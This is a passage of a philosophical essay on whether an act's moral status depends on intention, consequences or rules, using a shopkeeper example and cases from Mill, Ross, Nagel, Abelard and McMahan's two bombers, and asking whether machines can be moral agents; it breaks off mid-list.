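# Intention, Consequences and Rules: What Makes an Action Moral, and Who Can Act Morally

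## What is being judged: the act, the motive or the agent

The moral status of an action includes whether morality forbids, allows or requires it, and whether it reflects well or badly on whoever did it. Philosophers disagree about how much this status depends on the agent's intentions, the results of the act or the rules it follows. Some of the disagreement is real, but some arises because people use a single word, "right" or "moral", for verdicts on different things.

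Suppose a child buys a bar of chocolate, pays with a coin worth more than the price, and gets the correct change. The story has four versions. In the first, the shopkeeper cares about fairness and would think it shabby to cheat a child. In the second, the shopkeeper would gladly keep the change but fears for his reputation. In the third, a clerk follows the shop's rule, "give the change the till shows", without thinking about fairness. In the fourth, a vending machine registers the coin and drops the change into a tray.

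In all four versions, the child ends up with the same money and the behaviour fits the rule that customers get the change due to them. Few people think the four are alike in every moral respect, as they would be if results and rules settled every moral verdict, but explaining where the difference lies takes some care.

### Three questions about the change

Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether it was permissible to hand over that sum. The second is whether anyone deserves credit for handing it over. The third is whether the fair shopkeeper, the fearful one, the clerk or the machine can be judged morally at all.

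An act is permissible if morality does not forbid it. In his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon says that an act is impermissible if, in the circumstances, reasons count decisively against it, and permissible otherwise. If reasons count decisively in its favour, it is also required. Giving the child the correct change is required, because the money belongs to her. Giving it as one coin rather than five is permissible but not required. Both judgments are about the act as an option open to the agent.

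The moral worth of a right act is the credit its agent earns for the motive behind it. Immanuel Kant used a shopkeeper much like the fearful one to argue that a right act can lack moral worth. Whether an agent is blameworthy, meaning that he or she deserves blame, can also differ from whether the act was wrong. Suppose the till develops a fault overnight and the fair shopkeeper, trusting the display, gives the child too little change. The child has lost money that was hers, and in that sense the shopkeeper has wronged her, but hardly anyone would blame him.

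Giving someone credit for a single act is also narrower than judging their character. The fearful shopkeeper may be generous on most days and merely short of money this week.

The remaining question is about agency. A moral agent, in the sense most philosophers have in mind, is a being that can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Some authors use the term for much less, so it is worth checking which sense a writer has adopted before arguing with the conclusion. The definition concerns a capacity, which its owner may leave unused. The clerk gave no thought to fairness, but he could have done, and if the rule had told him to cheat the child we would ask why he went along with it. Nobody would put that question to the vending machine. We might put it to the person who set the machine up. (The word "amoral" blurs this difference, since it can mean either lacking the capacity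 for moral judgement or having it and not caring about its results.)

Strictly speaking, the question of agency comes before the others. If permissibility is a judgement about the options open to an agent, the machine did nothing permissible or impermissible when it dropped the coins, although its behaviour had a good result and fitted a rule.

In the dispute over intention, the "moral status" of an act means whether it is permissible. *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, uses the term this way: "The actor's intentions don't change the moral status of the action." On this view, intentions bear on whether the actor is blameworthy but do not change whether the action is permissible. "Moral status" is also commonly used of beings whose interests count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an animal may be said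 to have moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake. This second sense does not settle who can act well or badly, since a newborn baby's interests count but the baby is not a moral agent.

### Intention, motive and side effect

An agent's intention is what the agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to an end. The fearful shopkeeper aims to hand over the correct sum as a means of keeping his good name. A motive is the desire or concern that leads someone to form an intention, here the shopkeeper's fear of losing customers. A foreseen side effect is a result that the agent expects but does not aim at. The shopkeeper expects that paying the child will use up his last small coins and keep the next customer waiting, but he isn't trying to make anyone wait.

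Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used the death of King William II of England to distinguish kinds of intention. Sir Walter Tyrrel fatally wounded the king while they were out hunting stags, and in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* Bentham imagined several versions of what Tyrrel had in mind. If Tyrrel shot the king out of sheer hatred, the death was his end. If he wanted to rob the body, the death was a means. If he was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king as the stag, and shot anyway, the death was a side effect, because the prospect of it did not motivate him to shoot.

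Bentham nevertheless called the king's death intentional in all three versions. He called it "directly" intentional when it was an end or a means, and "obliquely" intentional when it was a side effect. Many present-day philosophers would say that in the stag version Tyrrel foresaw the danger to the king but did not intend his death. Everyday English allows both ways of talking. Scanlon points out that saying someone did a thing intentionally may mean only that she knew she was doing it. Asking what her intention was means asking why she did it, or which of the things she knew she was doing she saw as reasons to act. The modern dispute is mostly about this second, narrower sense.

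Some older texts are baffling without the distinction between intention and motive. Mill judged acts by the happiness they tend to produce, yet he wrote in *Utilitarianism* that the morality of an action depends "entirely upon the intention". By intention he meant what the agent wills to do, and by motive the feeling that makes him will it. A critic had put to him the case of a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in what he does as well as in his motive, because the rescue is only the first step of an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. Mill held that when a difference of motive makes no difference to what the agent does, it makes none to the morality of the act, though it makes a great difference to what we should think of the agent. He would have applied this to the two shopkeepers, who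 both will to hand over the correct sum but are moved by different feelings.

The border between intention and motive is not sharp. If the fearful shopkeeper's intention includes everything he aims at, it includes protecting his reputation, so he and the fair shopkeeper differ in intention as well as motive. Anscombe (1957) observed in *Intention* that ordinary speech does not strongly distinguish the two notions and that "motive" is the wider one. Some motives are backward-looking. A man who kills in revenge acts because of what happened to his brother and need not be trying to bring about any further result. Anscombe also denied that motives are causes, so on her view a motive "leads" to an intention only in a loose sense.

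Calling a result a side effect does not by itself excuse it. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man pumps water into a house, knowing that it will poison the people inside, and explains that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. On her account, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional, but it is hard to imagine anyone excusing him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* likewise warns that classifying civilian deaths in war as unintended does not show that the soldiers bear no responsibility for them, or that they acted permissibly.

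### Irrelevant to the act, decisive for the credit

With these terms, one can hold both that an agent's intention never affects whether an act is permissible and that it determines whether the act earns credit, although the two views sound as if they conflict.

W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, held that a person's motive affects the moral worth of an act but not whether the act fulfils a duty. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he discusses a man who pays a debt solely to avoid a lawsuit. Ross thought that the man has done his duty by paying, but that his doing it has no moral worth. Someone who pays the same sum from a sense of duty performs the same duty and deserves credit for it. Ross also thought that a man who paid every debt and told every truth for selfish reasons would have neglected another important duty,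 that of cultivating a sense of duty in himself.

The two claims are compatible because permissibility and moral worth can depend on different things. Suppose permissibility depends only on the act and its circumstances, while moral worth also depends on the agent's reasons. Then replacing the fair shopkeeper with the fearful one, with everything else fixed, changes how much credit the shopkeeper deserves but not whether the act is permissible.

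Wrong acts can also come from good motives. Suppose the fair shopkeeper feels sorry for the child and slips her a banknote from a till that belongs to his business partner. He acts out of kindness, but the money isn't his to give. To describe such cases, Ross proposed using "act" for the thing done and "action" for the doing of it from a certain motive, so that a wrong act could be a morally good action. In *The Right and the Morally Good*, a commentary on the opening of Ross's earlier book, Crisp notes that visiting a sick friend is both a thing done and a doing, so the distinction is less straightforward than it looks. Crisp suggests that Ross's "act" is a doing considered apart from its motive, and his "action" is the same doing considered together with its motive. Later writers have not kept to Ross's usage (Scanlon speaks of the permissibility of "actions"), so a reader has to check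 what a verdict is about and can't rely on the noun.

Judith Jarvis Thomson separated the judgment of the act from the judgment of the agent in a case that Scanlon discusses. A patient is dying in great pain and wants a drug that will relieve the pain and also kill him. The doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, relishing the thought of his death. The doctor has a serious moral fault, but in Thomson's view that does not make it impermissible for her to give the drug, or mean that the patient has to wait for a doctor with better intentions.

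This shows that someone who thinks intention is irrelevant to permissibility can still care a great deal about intentions, but it doesn't show that the view is correct. Mill and Ross both treated motive as a matter for judging the agent, though they disagreed about what makes acts right. Mill looked to happiness, while Ross thought that a promise could bind us even where breaking it would do as much good.

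### Conforming to a rule, following it, and acting from moral reasons

The four versions of the case also differ in how the behaviour is connected to the rule. To conform to a rule is to behave as it requires, for any reason or none, and all four do that. To follow a rule is to behave as it requires because one takes it as a guide, as the clerk does with the rule about the till. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that the money is the child's. Only the fair shopkeeper acts from moral reasons, which means doing what is right because of the considerations that make it right, or because it is right.

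The fearful shopkeeper is no less thoughtful than the fair one. He may have carefully weighed the risk of a complaint against the value of the coins, but his reasons aren't moral ones. The clerk only reads a number off a display, so he exercises no moral judgement, in the sense of working out or recognising what is right in a case and why.

A small change in the circumstances brings these differences out:

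- If the child is a tourist who will never come back and nobody is watching, the fearful shopkeeper has lost his reason to pay in full.
- If the owner brings in a new rule that rounds all change down, the clerk who goes on applying rules without a thought will round it down. The fair shopkeeper would balk.
- If someone loads the wrong coins into the vending machine, it pays out the wrong sum, and it would be odd to say that it had misunderstood the rule.

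What counts as following a rule depends on the rule. According to Scanlon, a person follows a moral principle by treating as decisive the reasons that the principle identifies as decisive. By that standard, the clerk follows the shop's rule but no principle of fairness, because the child's claim to the money plays no part in what he does. His conduct conforms to the principle of fairness only because whoever wrote the shop's rule made it require the same conduct.

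### The main positions

Consequentialists hold that an act's actual or expected consequences determine whether it is right. Others hold that an act is right if it follows certain rules or fulfils certain duties, whatever the agent hoped to gain by it.

Defenders of the principle of double effect disagree with both. They hold that it is sometimes permissible to cause a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the principle with two bombers who are certain to kill the same number of civilians. One aims at a military target and foresees the deaths, while the other aims at the deaths to break the enemy's resolve. On this view, only the first acts permissibly. Barbara Herman gives motive a larger role. According to course notes from Pomona College, she thinks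 we are obliged to have good motives, and that intentions are usually essential to whether an action is right or wrong.

The main rival to these views is what Thomson called the irrelevance of intentions to permissibility. *Intentions, Permissibility and the Reasons for Which We Act* (Heuer, 2015) explains that its supporters still think intentions matter morally, but to the goodness or badness of the agent, or to the praise and blame an action deserves. *Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon, 2008) develops a version of this view in which blame is a response to the "meaning" of an action, which depends on the agent's reasons in a way that the action's permissibility does not.

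Some philosophers follow Kant in holding that a right act has moral worth, so that the agent deserves credit for it, only if she does it from duty. Others hold that it is enough for her to be moved by the considerations that make the act right, whether or not she thinks of duty.

A strict definition of moral agency includes only beings that can act from moral reasons. Weaker definitions include anything that does good or harm through behaviour it can adjust without a person directing it. A vending machine doesn't meet these weaker definitions, but a more complex machine might.

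## The view that consequences or rules alone make an act right

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill wrote that someone who saves another from drowning does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of being paid. The rescuer's hope of a reward doesn't change the fact that he saved a life.

An act consequentialist judges each act by comparing its results with those of the other acts open to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives the usual criterion that an act is wrong if and only if it results in less good than some available alternative would have. Bentham, Mill and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick measured the good in pleasure and the absence of pain, and counted everyone's pleasure and pain equally. J. J. C. Smart defended a related view in the twentieth century. The agent's reasons play no part in the criterion, so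 if two people face the same options and do the same thing with the same results, they have acted equally rightly, even if one was thinking only of money.

The agent need not be thinking about consequences either. Consequentialists rarely recommend that people decide what to do by adding up the results each time. People seldom know what the results will be, and finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, often in their own favour. Some philosophers add that trust would break down if everyone expected others to break promises whenever doing so would have better results, though others doubt this. Mill, Sidgwick and Smart thought that people should usually live by familiar rules such as "don't lie". They treated these rules as a method for choosing acts, but still judged whether an act was right by its results.

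### Mill's footnote about the tyrant

The Rev. J. Llewelyn Davies objected to Mill's remark about the drowning man with the example of the tyrant who rescues his enemy in order to torture him. Mill replied in a footnote to an early edition of the book that Davies had confused motive with intention. If Davies had said that the rightness of the rescue depends on the intention, Mill wrote, "no utilitarian would have differed from him".

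Mill's claim that the morality of an action depends "entirely" on the intention does not fit the usual picture of him. In an 1838 essay, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill* quotes, he held that the morality of actions depends on the consequences they tend to produce. It is unclear how both claims can be true.

One answer is that Mill's "intention" covers everything the agent expects to bring about. Bentham had already counted foreseen side effects as "obliquely" intentional, and Sidgwick later counted as intended all the consequences the agent foresees as certain or probable. On this reading, the footnote makes morality depend on the consequences the agent foresees. Another answer is that the intention determines which act we are judging. Mill thought of an action as a volition to produce an effect, followed by the effect. The tyrant's volition includes the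 torture, so the act to assess is the rescue and torture together, and that act tends to produce misery.

Neither answer makes a bad intention wrong apart from the harm intended. But Mill can't have been judging acts by their actual results alone. Suppose the enemy slips off the deck as soon as the tyrant has hauled him up, and swims to safety. The tyrant has saved a man's life, but Mill's reply still seems to imply that the tyrant acted wrongly.

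Mill also needs to explain why the torture is part of the tyrant's act when the reward is not part of the paid rescuer's, since both men want something beyond the rescue. His test is whether the motive makes a difference to what the agent does. The tyrant's purpose requires him to do something else terrible, whereas the paid rescuer only has to accept payment. If the rescuer planned to leave the man in the water until he signed away his house, that would be a different act. This test is plausible, but it requires us to say where one act stops and the next begins, and Mill's footnote contains no general rule for that.

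Davies's second case is a man who betrays a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure the friend. Davies asked whether a utilitarian must call this a crime, as much as if the man had acted from the meanest motive. To apply Mill's distinction, we can imagine a second man who commits the same betrayal for a bribe, knowing that it will save the friend. If the two men will the same act with the same effects, both acts are right. We still learn a good deal about the second man from his motive, since it may reveal a disposition likely to lead to harmful acts.

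### The doctor and the three drugs

Mill's focus on what the agent wills doesn't settle how to judge an act when the agent is unsure of its results. In *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, Jackson (1991) imagined a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which.

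Suppose a complete cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure. To find the expected value of prescribing a drug, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. For B, this gives (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1,000) = −495.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
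| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Obviously she should prescribe A. But if B is the cure, prescribing B would have had the best result, so a criterion based on actual results makes it wrong to prescribe A. Her ignorance is no defense of the criterion, because she knows in advance that A is not the best drug. She just doesn't know which of the others is.

Smart's solution was to call the act that in fact has the best results "right" and the act with the best prospects "rational". The doctor would then know that prescribing A is not right, but also that she ought to do it. It is hard to see how that sense of "right" would be useful to her. Judging acts by their actual results also requires a fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, and it is doubtful that such a fact exists for acts whose effects last for centuries. Hajek, in *Consequentialism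 Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, calls the foundations of this "objective" consequentialism "highly dubious" and considers whether probabilities based on the agent's evidence could solve this problem.

Mill gives a further argument for judging acts by their expected results. He thought that calling an act wrong implies that someone ought to be punished for it, if only by his own conscience. Nobody deserves punishment for results he could not have foreseen, so if Mill is right about what "wrong" implies, an act cannot be wrong merely because it turned out badly. Mill's claim about the word is the weak point. When the till broke down overnight and the fair shopkeeper gave the child too little change, we could say that he had wronged her without being to blame. A defender of expected value has to say that he did nothing wrong, or find another name for what the child can complain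 about.

On the expected-value view, the right choice depends on the doctor's evidence. If a laboratory tells her that the probability of B being the cure is above about 99.8 per cent, B becomes the right choice. Jackson similarly argues that we have a consequentialist reason to concentrate on friends and family, because we can predict the effects of our acts on people we know more reliably than the effects on strangers.

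The doctor's aims do not affect the calculation. If she dislikes the patient and picks A because it will leave him itching, the expected value of A is still 8, so she has prescribed the right drug. A kind doctor who prescribes B on a hunch acts wrongly, even if the patient recovers, because the evidence has to justify the probabilities.

Aims can still matter indirectly, as evidence of what will happen. The tyrant's plan makes it likely that torture will follow the rescue, so the rescue has a terrible expected value. The plan counts only for this reason, so it would count just as heavily against the same rescue by a kind-hearted sailor who knew of it.

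### Judging the rule instead of the act

Act consequentialism has implications that most people find hard to accept, whether it judges acts by their actual or expected results. On this view, a murder is not wrong if it would do slightly more good than anything else the murderer could do. Rule consequentialists avoid this by judging rules by their consequences and acts by whether they follow those rules. George Berkeley had this idea in 1712, when he wrote that we frame a rule for the good of mankind but must shape our practice by the rule.

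Hooker's *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) gives the best-known modern version of rule consequentialism. Hooker holds that a set of rules is justified if its general internalization has at least as much expected overall value as that of any alternative set. An act is right if those rules permit it. A society that taught its members to murder whenever they judged it for the best would probably go much worse than one that taught them not to murder, so murder is wrong on this view even when it would have better consequences.

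Hooker speaks of internalization because a rule can do good or harm apart from the acts it leads to. People may feel safer because they know that their neighbours accept a rule against violence. The burden of teaching a rule also counts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a demanding code would do 5 units more good than a simple one once people had accepted it, but getting them to accept it takes away 7 units, against 1 for the simple code, so the simple code does 1 unit more good overall.

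A rule consequentialist judges an act only by whether it conforms to the best rules. The fair shopkeeper, the fearful one and the clerk all give the child her money, so on this view all three act rightly.

Intention can still matter because of what the rules say. A rule against lying forbids people to say what they believe is false in order to deceive, so an actor who says something false on stage doesn't break it. Hooker's formula also allows a stricter rule against aiming at someone's death than against causing it as a side effect, if teaching the stricter rule would do the most good. Defenders of double effect draw the same distinction, but they don't make it depend on the results of teaching it. How far rule consequentialism can ignore intentions therefore depends partly on facts about human psychology.

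### Ross on whether we can have a duty to have a motive

Ross agreed that motives do not make acts right, but he was not a consequentialist. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he says that if keeping a promise and helping someone to whom he had promised nothing would do equal good, he would not hesitate to regard keeping the promise as his duty. If only the amount of good mattered, the two acts would be equally right. He leaves motives out because of what a duty is.

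According to *The General Nature of What Is Right*, to act from love is to think that an act would promote someone's welfare and to want to do it for that reason. Nobody can produce such a thought or desire by deciding to. Ross wrote, "I can cultivate motives; but I cannot manufacture them at a moment's notice." He concluded that having a certain motive is never part of a person's duty, because a duty is something a person has to do here and now, and nobody can have a duty to do what they cannot do.

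Ross at first took Kant to be the great defender of duties to act from a motive, but later changed his mind. Walschots (2022), in *Kant and the Duty to Act from Duty*, argues that Kant agreed with the later Ross, because Kant thought a duty to feel love is absurd, since we cannot love people on command. Kant asked only that we strive over time to make duty a sufficient motive.

One objection to the principle that "ought" implies "can" is that if I make a promise and then culpably make it impossible to keep, I still seem to be obliged to keep it. Crisp suggests replying on Ross's behalf that people can criticise me for making the promise impossible to keep when I could still have kept it. That seems enough to save the principle.

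Ross's argument is weaker against prohibitions. Nobody can summon benevolence at will, but we can usually avoid acting out of malice by not acting. In a story Ross discusses, Plato tells a slave that he would have punished him if he had not been angry. On Ross's reading, Plato held back because he saw that anger made him a bad judge of whether the slave deserved punishment, not because he thought anger would make the punishment wrong. This account is sensible, but it goes beyond the claim that we cannot choose our motives.

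Ross's second argument concerns the sense of duty, which he thought the best motive. Suppose my duty is to do act A from the sense of duty, which is the thought that A is my duty. Then my duty is to do A from the thought that my duty is to do A. But on this theory that thought is false, because my duty is to do A *from a certain motive*, not simply to do A. If I correct the thought, it becomes "my duty is to do A from the thought that my duty is to do A", which still ends with the same mistake, and so will every further correction.

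Ross's regress argument works against the claim that our only duty is to act from duty, which is all he said it proved. It does not obviously work against someone who thinks we have a plain duty to do A and a further duty to do it from the sense of duty. L. A. Reid defended a view like this, and Ross replied by repeating his first argument, that nobody can effectively choose which motive will be uppermost. Walschots distinguishes another regress, described by Henry Allison and other Kant scholars, in which every duty brings with it a further duty to fulfil it from duty, and so on without end. Walschots thinks both regresses are irrelevant if we can't choose our motives.

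Ross's argument therefore depends mostly on his claim about what we can choose, and that claim is about motives. But we can choose our intentions. The tyrant may be unable to stop hating his enemy, but he can give up his plan to torture him. So Ross has not shown that we can have no duties about what to aim at. His own account of acts even includes some intention, since he applies "right" and "wrong" to a person's "setting himself" to bring about a change.

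Ross's dispute with H. W. B. Joseph shows how much depends on where one draws the line between motive and intention. Joseph imagined three guests who each eat a plate of oysters. One likes them, another loathes them but does not want to hurt the host's feelings, and the third wants to stop a neighbour he dislikes from getting two portions. Joseph thought these were three different acts. Ross replied that all three guests set themselves to eat a plate of oysters, and that we can ask whether that is right without asking about the motive, just as we can ask about a body's size without asking about its shape. But one could also say that the third guest sets himself to deprive his neighbour. Ross treats this as a motive, but someone else might call it an intention.

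### The two drivers

If results decide whether an act is right, luck does too. *Responsibility and Moral Luck*, by McCracken and Stanley, reprints the essay in which Thomas Nagel pressed this problem. Suppose two drivers have both neglected to have their brakes checked, and a child runs in front of only one of them, who cannot stop in time. Both were equally negligent and neither controls where children run, yet the driver who kills the child will blame himself far more, and everyone else will blame him far more too. Nagel calls it moral luck when we judge someone for what he does even though a significant aspect of it depends on factors beyond his control.

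If actual results determine whether an act is right, the problem goes beyond blame. One driver may have acted wrongly and the other not, because checking the second driver's brakes would have turned out to be wasted effort. On the expected-value view, the same verdict applies to both. A death counts for −1,000 on the scale used for the drugs, so if driving on unchecked brakes carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing someone, the expected harm is 0.02. If skipping the check saves trouble worth only 0.01, both drivers ought to have had their brakes checked, whatever happened afterwards.

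The difference in blame still needs explaining. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), Michael Zimmerman separates how much a person is responsible for from how responsible he is. The unlucky driver is responsible for a death as well as for his negligence, but he is no more blameworthy than the lucky one. Henning Jensen also thinks the two drivers are equally culpable, and gives a consequentialist reason for treating them differently. Everyone takes some risks, and if we blamed people severely for each of them, we would demand so much care that nobody could function. Critics object that we also believe the unlucky driver deserves the harsher treatment. However, there is some experimental evidence that people blame both drivers equally when they compare them side by side.

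Nagel saw the appeal of judging a decision by the probabilities, but he thought this left something out. Suppose I carelessly leave a baby in a running bath. As I rush upstairs, I know that if the baby has drowned, I have done something awful, and if it hasn't, I have merely been careless. A consequentialist can accept this description if "something awful" refers to the death I have caused. Nagel's revolutionary is harder to accommodate, because he will be responsible for pointless suffering if he fails but "justified by the outcome" if he succeeds. On the expected-value view, the revolt was right or wrong when he began it, and success can't change that. I think most consequentialists should accept this. We can be glad that a reckless revolution succeeded without thinking it was right to start it.

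Nagel thought that if we set aside luck in how things turn out, we are left with an inner act of will, which we assess by its motive and intention. But he thought luck affects this act too, since character and circumstances shape what a person wills. If we set aside everything beyond a person's control, he argued, nothing or almost nothing is left to judge. The expected-value view judges the act by the evidence about its consequences, rather than by the will behind it. A third driver might have the same unchecked brakes on the same road, but have skipped the check because he hopes that a child will run out. If his hope makes an accident no more likely, his driving has the same expected value as the other two drivers', so the verdict on it is the same.

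## The view that a bad intention can make an act wrong

Most people think the driver who hopes that a child will run out does something worse than the two careless drivers. An act consequentialist can agree that he is a worse man. Other philosophers claim that an agent's intention can make an act itself wrong when it would otherwise have been permissible.

### Abelard's two hangmen

Peter Abelard, a twelfth-century French philosopher and theologian, held an extreme version of this view. In his *Ethics* he imagined two men who hang the same criminal, one out of zeal for justice and the other out of an old hatred. Abelard thought that the first man acts well and the second badly, although they do the same deed and justice requires it. In another work, quoted in Lex Christianorum's *Peter Abelard and Natural Law* (2010), he wrote that actions "in themselves" are "all indifferent". In *On Sin*,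 Abelard compared a deed to the sentence "Socrates is seated", which is true at one time and false at another although the words stay the same. A man can likewise do the same thing twice, well the first time and badly the second, if his intention has changed.

Abelard thought that sin consists in consenting to do what one knows God forbids. Feeling lust is not yet a sin, but consenting to it is, and carrying out the deed does not add to the sin. *Know Thyself*, an essay on Abelard's *Ethics*, gives the example of a man who sets out to commit adultery and is refused. On his view, the man is as guilty as if he had succeeded, so luck in how things turn out, which troubled Nagel, makes no difference to guilt.

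According to *Peter Abelard*, an account of the philosopher's ethics, the view implies that those who persecuted the martyrs did not necessarily sin, because they may have believed that they were pleasing God. Abelard did not conclude that they acted well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard* explains that, for him, goodness requires a person to intend to show love of God and neighbour and to be correct in that intention, so even he needed a standard outside the agent's mind.

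It is also unclear what he would have told the second hangman to do. If the sentence is just and nobody else is on duty, the hangman's hatred is hardly a reason to let the criminal go. Ross could have described the case in nearly the same words, as a right act done from a bad motive. The example shows that the two men deserve different judgements, but it does not show that either of them should have refused to carry out the execution.

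### The four conditions of double effect

Defenders of the principle of double effect claim that some intentions make an act impermissible. They usually trace the principle to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence in the thirteenth century. Augustine had taught that a private person may not kill even to save his own life, because such killing comes from excessive self-love. Aquinas disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing, "Nothing hinders one act from having two effects, only one of which is intended." A man who defends himself intends to stay alive, and the attacker's death is an unintended effect. Aquinas added that the man acts unlawfully if he uses more violence than he needs. This can be read as a warning against making the attacker's death one's goal, since someone with that goal will fight more viciously than self-defence requires.

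Joseph Mangan gave a standard modern statement in 1949. An agent who foresees that an act will have both a good and a bad effect may do it only if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is good, or at least indifferent, in itself. A witness can't excuse perjury by saying that he merely foresaw the harm it would do.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect. This rules out killing a healthy patient so that his organs can save five others.
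4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if she aims only to relieve the pain.

Many defenders add that the agent must look for less harmful alternatives. Michael Walzer, who wrote about the ethics of war, argued that agents must also accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce the harm they foresee.

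The principle does not forbid every intended harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life intends the loss of the leg, and few people would object. The traditional Catholic version absolutely forbids intending the death of an innocent person. In secular versions, an intended harm may be permissible but needs a stronger justification than an equally serious harm caused as a side effect.

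### Anscombe's argument against Sidgwick

Anscombe thought that ethics could not do without the distinction between intended and merely foreseen consequences. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she attacked Sidgwick for counting every foreseen consequence as intended. She imagined a man responsible for supporting a child. It would be bad of him to stop because he was tired of paying, or to put pressure on someone else. Suppose, though, that he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support for the child. On Sidgwick's view, he is as responsible for the child's loss if he goes to prison as if he had simply stopped paying. He therefore has to ask whether the disgraceful act or the loss of support is worse, and he may well conclude that he should do the disgraceful thing.

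She thought the same reasoning would undermine every absolute prohibition. Suppose a gunman tells me to kill one innocent person or he will kill five. If I am as responsible for the deaths I foresee as for those I intend, refusing makes me responsible for five deaths, and I can only compare the numbers. But I can always keep a rule against *intending* the death of the innocent, by refusing.

This is a good argument for anyone who already believes in absolute prohibitions. Mill would have replied that the man should compare the results. Someone could also avoid the gunman's trap without mentioning intention, by saying that killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing. That distinction doesn't help with the two bombers, since both of them kill.

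### The plans of the two bombers

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, describes two bombers who differ only in their intentions. Both are fighting a just war and drop the same bombs on a military facility next to a children's hospital. In each case the bombs flatten both buildings, kill the same children and bring victory.

The tactical bomber plans to win the war by destroying the facility, which will cripple the enemy's forces. The children's deaths are not a step in this plan. If the nurses had moved the children away, the plan would have worked just as well. The terror bomber plans to frighten the government into surrendering by killing the children. He bombs the facility only because that is the best way to cause an explosion large enough to destroy the hospital. If the government learned that the children were safe, his plan would fail.

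If the victory is important enough to satisfy the fourth condition for one bomber, it is important enough for the other. But the terror bomber intends the bad effect and uses it as his means, so he fails the second and third conditions. Defenders of double effect conclude that he acts impermissibly and the tactical bomber does not.

An act can meet one of these two conditions and fail the other. McMahan imagines a tactical bomber who destroys the facility as planned, but the children's deaths so horrify the government that it surrenders before the military loss has any effect. The deaths bring about the victory, although the bomber never planned it that way. Thomson thought this could hardly show that he acted impermissibly, and McMahan agrees with her. If they are right, we should apply the third condition to the bomber's plan rather than to the chain of causes that happened to follow.

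### Using people for one's purposes

The children die either way, so it is not obvious why the plan should matter this much. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, answered that the terror bomber offensively presumes that his victims are available for his purposes. The tactical bomber may care too little about the children, but he does not presume that they are there to help him win.

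Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, finds Quinn's justification of the doctrine more precise than another, which implausibly implies that it is wrong even to benefit people as a means. But Reibetanz objects that people can do permissible things for the reasons Quinn condemns. If acting for those reasons is always wrong, Quinn's justification will rule out some of the acts that the doctrine was supposed to allow.

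McMahan is willing to accept something like this. Suppose a commander has good reason to destroy the facility, and his only competent pilot would fly the mission in order to kill the children. McMahan thinks the commander may send him, but that the pilot acts impermissibly when he drops the bombs. The commander is responsible for what his pilot does, while the pilot is responsible for his own intentions. This is consistent, though it means that the commander may order an act that the pilot may not do.

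Frances Kamm, another critic of double effect, argues that the children have no right that the bomber act only for a good reason, because a better reason would not change how the bombing affects them. McMahan replies with a case about killing and letting die. An innocent man is about to be murdered. You could save him by shooting the murderer, but the gun's recoil would break several of your bones, so you are not obliged to. You then realise that the innocent man's organs could save several other people, and that the murderer might damage them. So you accept the broken bones and shoot the innocent man in the head yourself.

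Killing him seems wrong, even though he would have died at the same time anyway and so is no worse off. Kamm and Thomson both believe that killing is often worse than letting die. If they agree about this case, they accept that a fact about the agent can decide whether an act is permissible even when it makes no difference to the victim. This weakens Kamm's objection, but it doesn't show that intention is such a fact, since whether I kill someone or let him die depends on what I do, not only on what I am thinking.

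### What McMahan concludes about war and terrorism

McMahan thought that by 2009 double effect had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. When he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, he saw submissions that dismissed it in a footnote. It still has defenders, including Moschella (2023) in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. But McMahan worried about what its critics would put in its place.

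Almost any modern war kills innocent people, yet most of us believe that some wars are justified and that terrorism almost never is. The traditional explanation is that terrorists intend to kill innocent people to frighten others, while soldiers in a just war kill them only as a side effect. McMahan argues that without this explanation, we have to accept terrorism, become pacifists, or find another way to distinguish terrorism from just war. Jonathan Bennett accepted that terror bombing might be "morally all right" if the bomber had considered the harm to civilians and looked for less lethal alternatives. Most people can't accept either that view or pacifism.

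McMahan considers several other explanations:

- Lionel McPherson says that terrorist groups act without the authority of the people they claim to represent. But elected governments ordered the bombing of German cities and the destruction of Hiroshima, which McMahan counts as terrorism and thinks no less wrong for having popular support.
- Thomson suggested in her earlier work that terror bombing is mostly, or even always, unnecessary for any acceptable aim. On this account, it would apparently be permissible if it worked a little better than attacking military targets.
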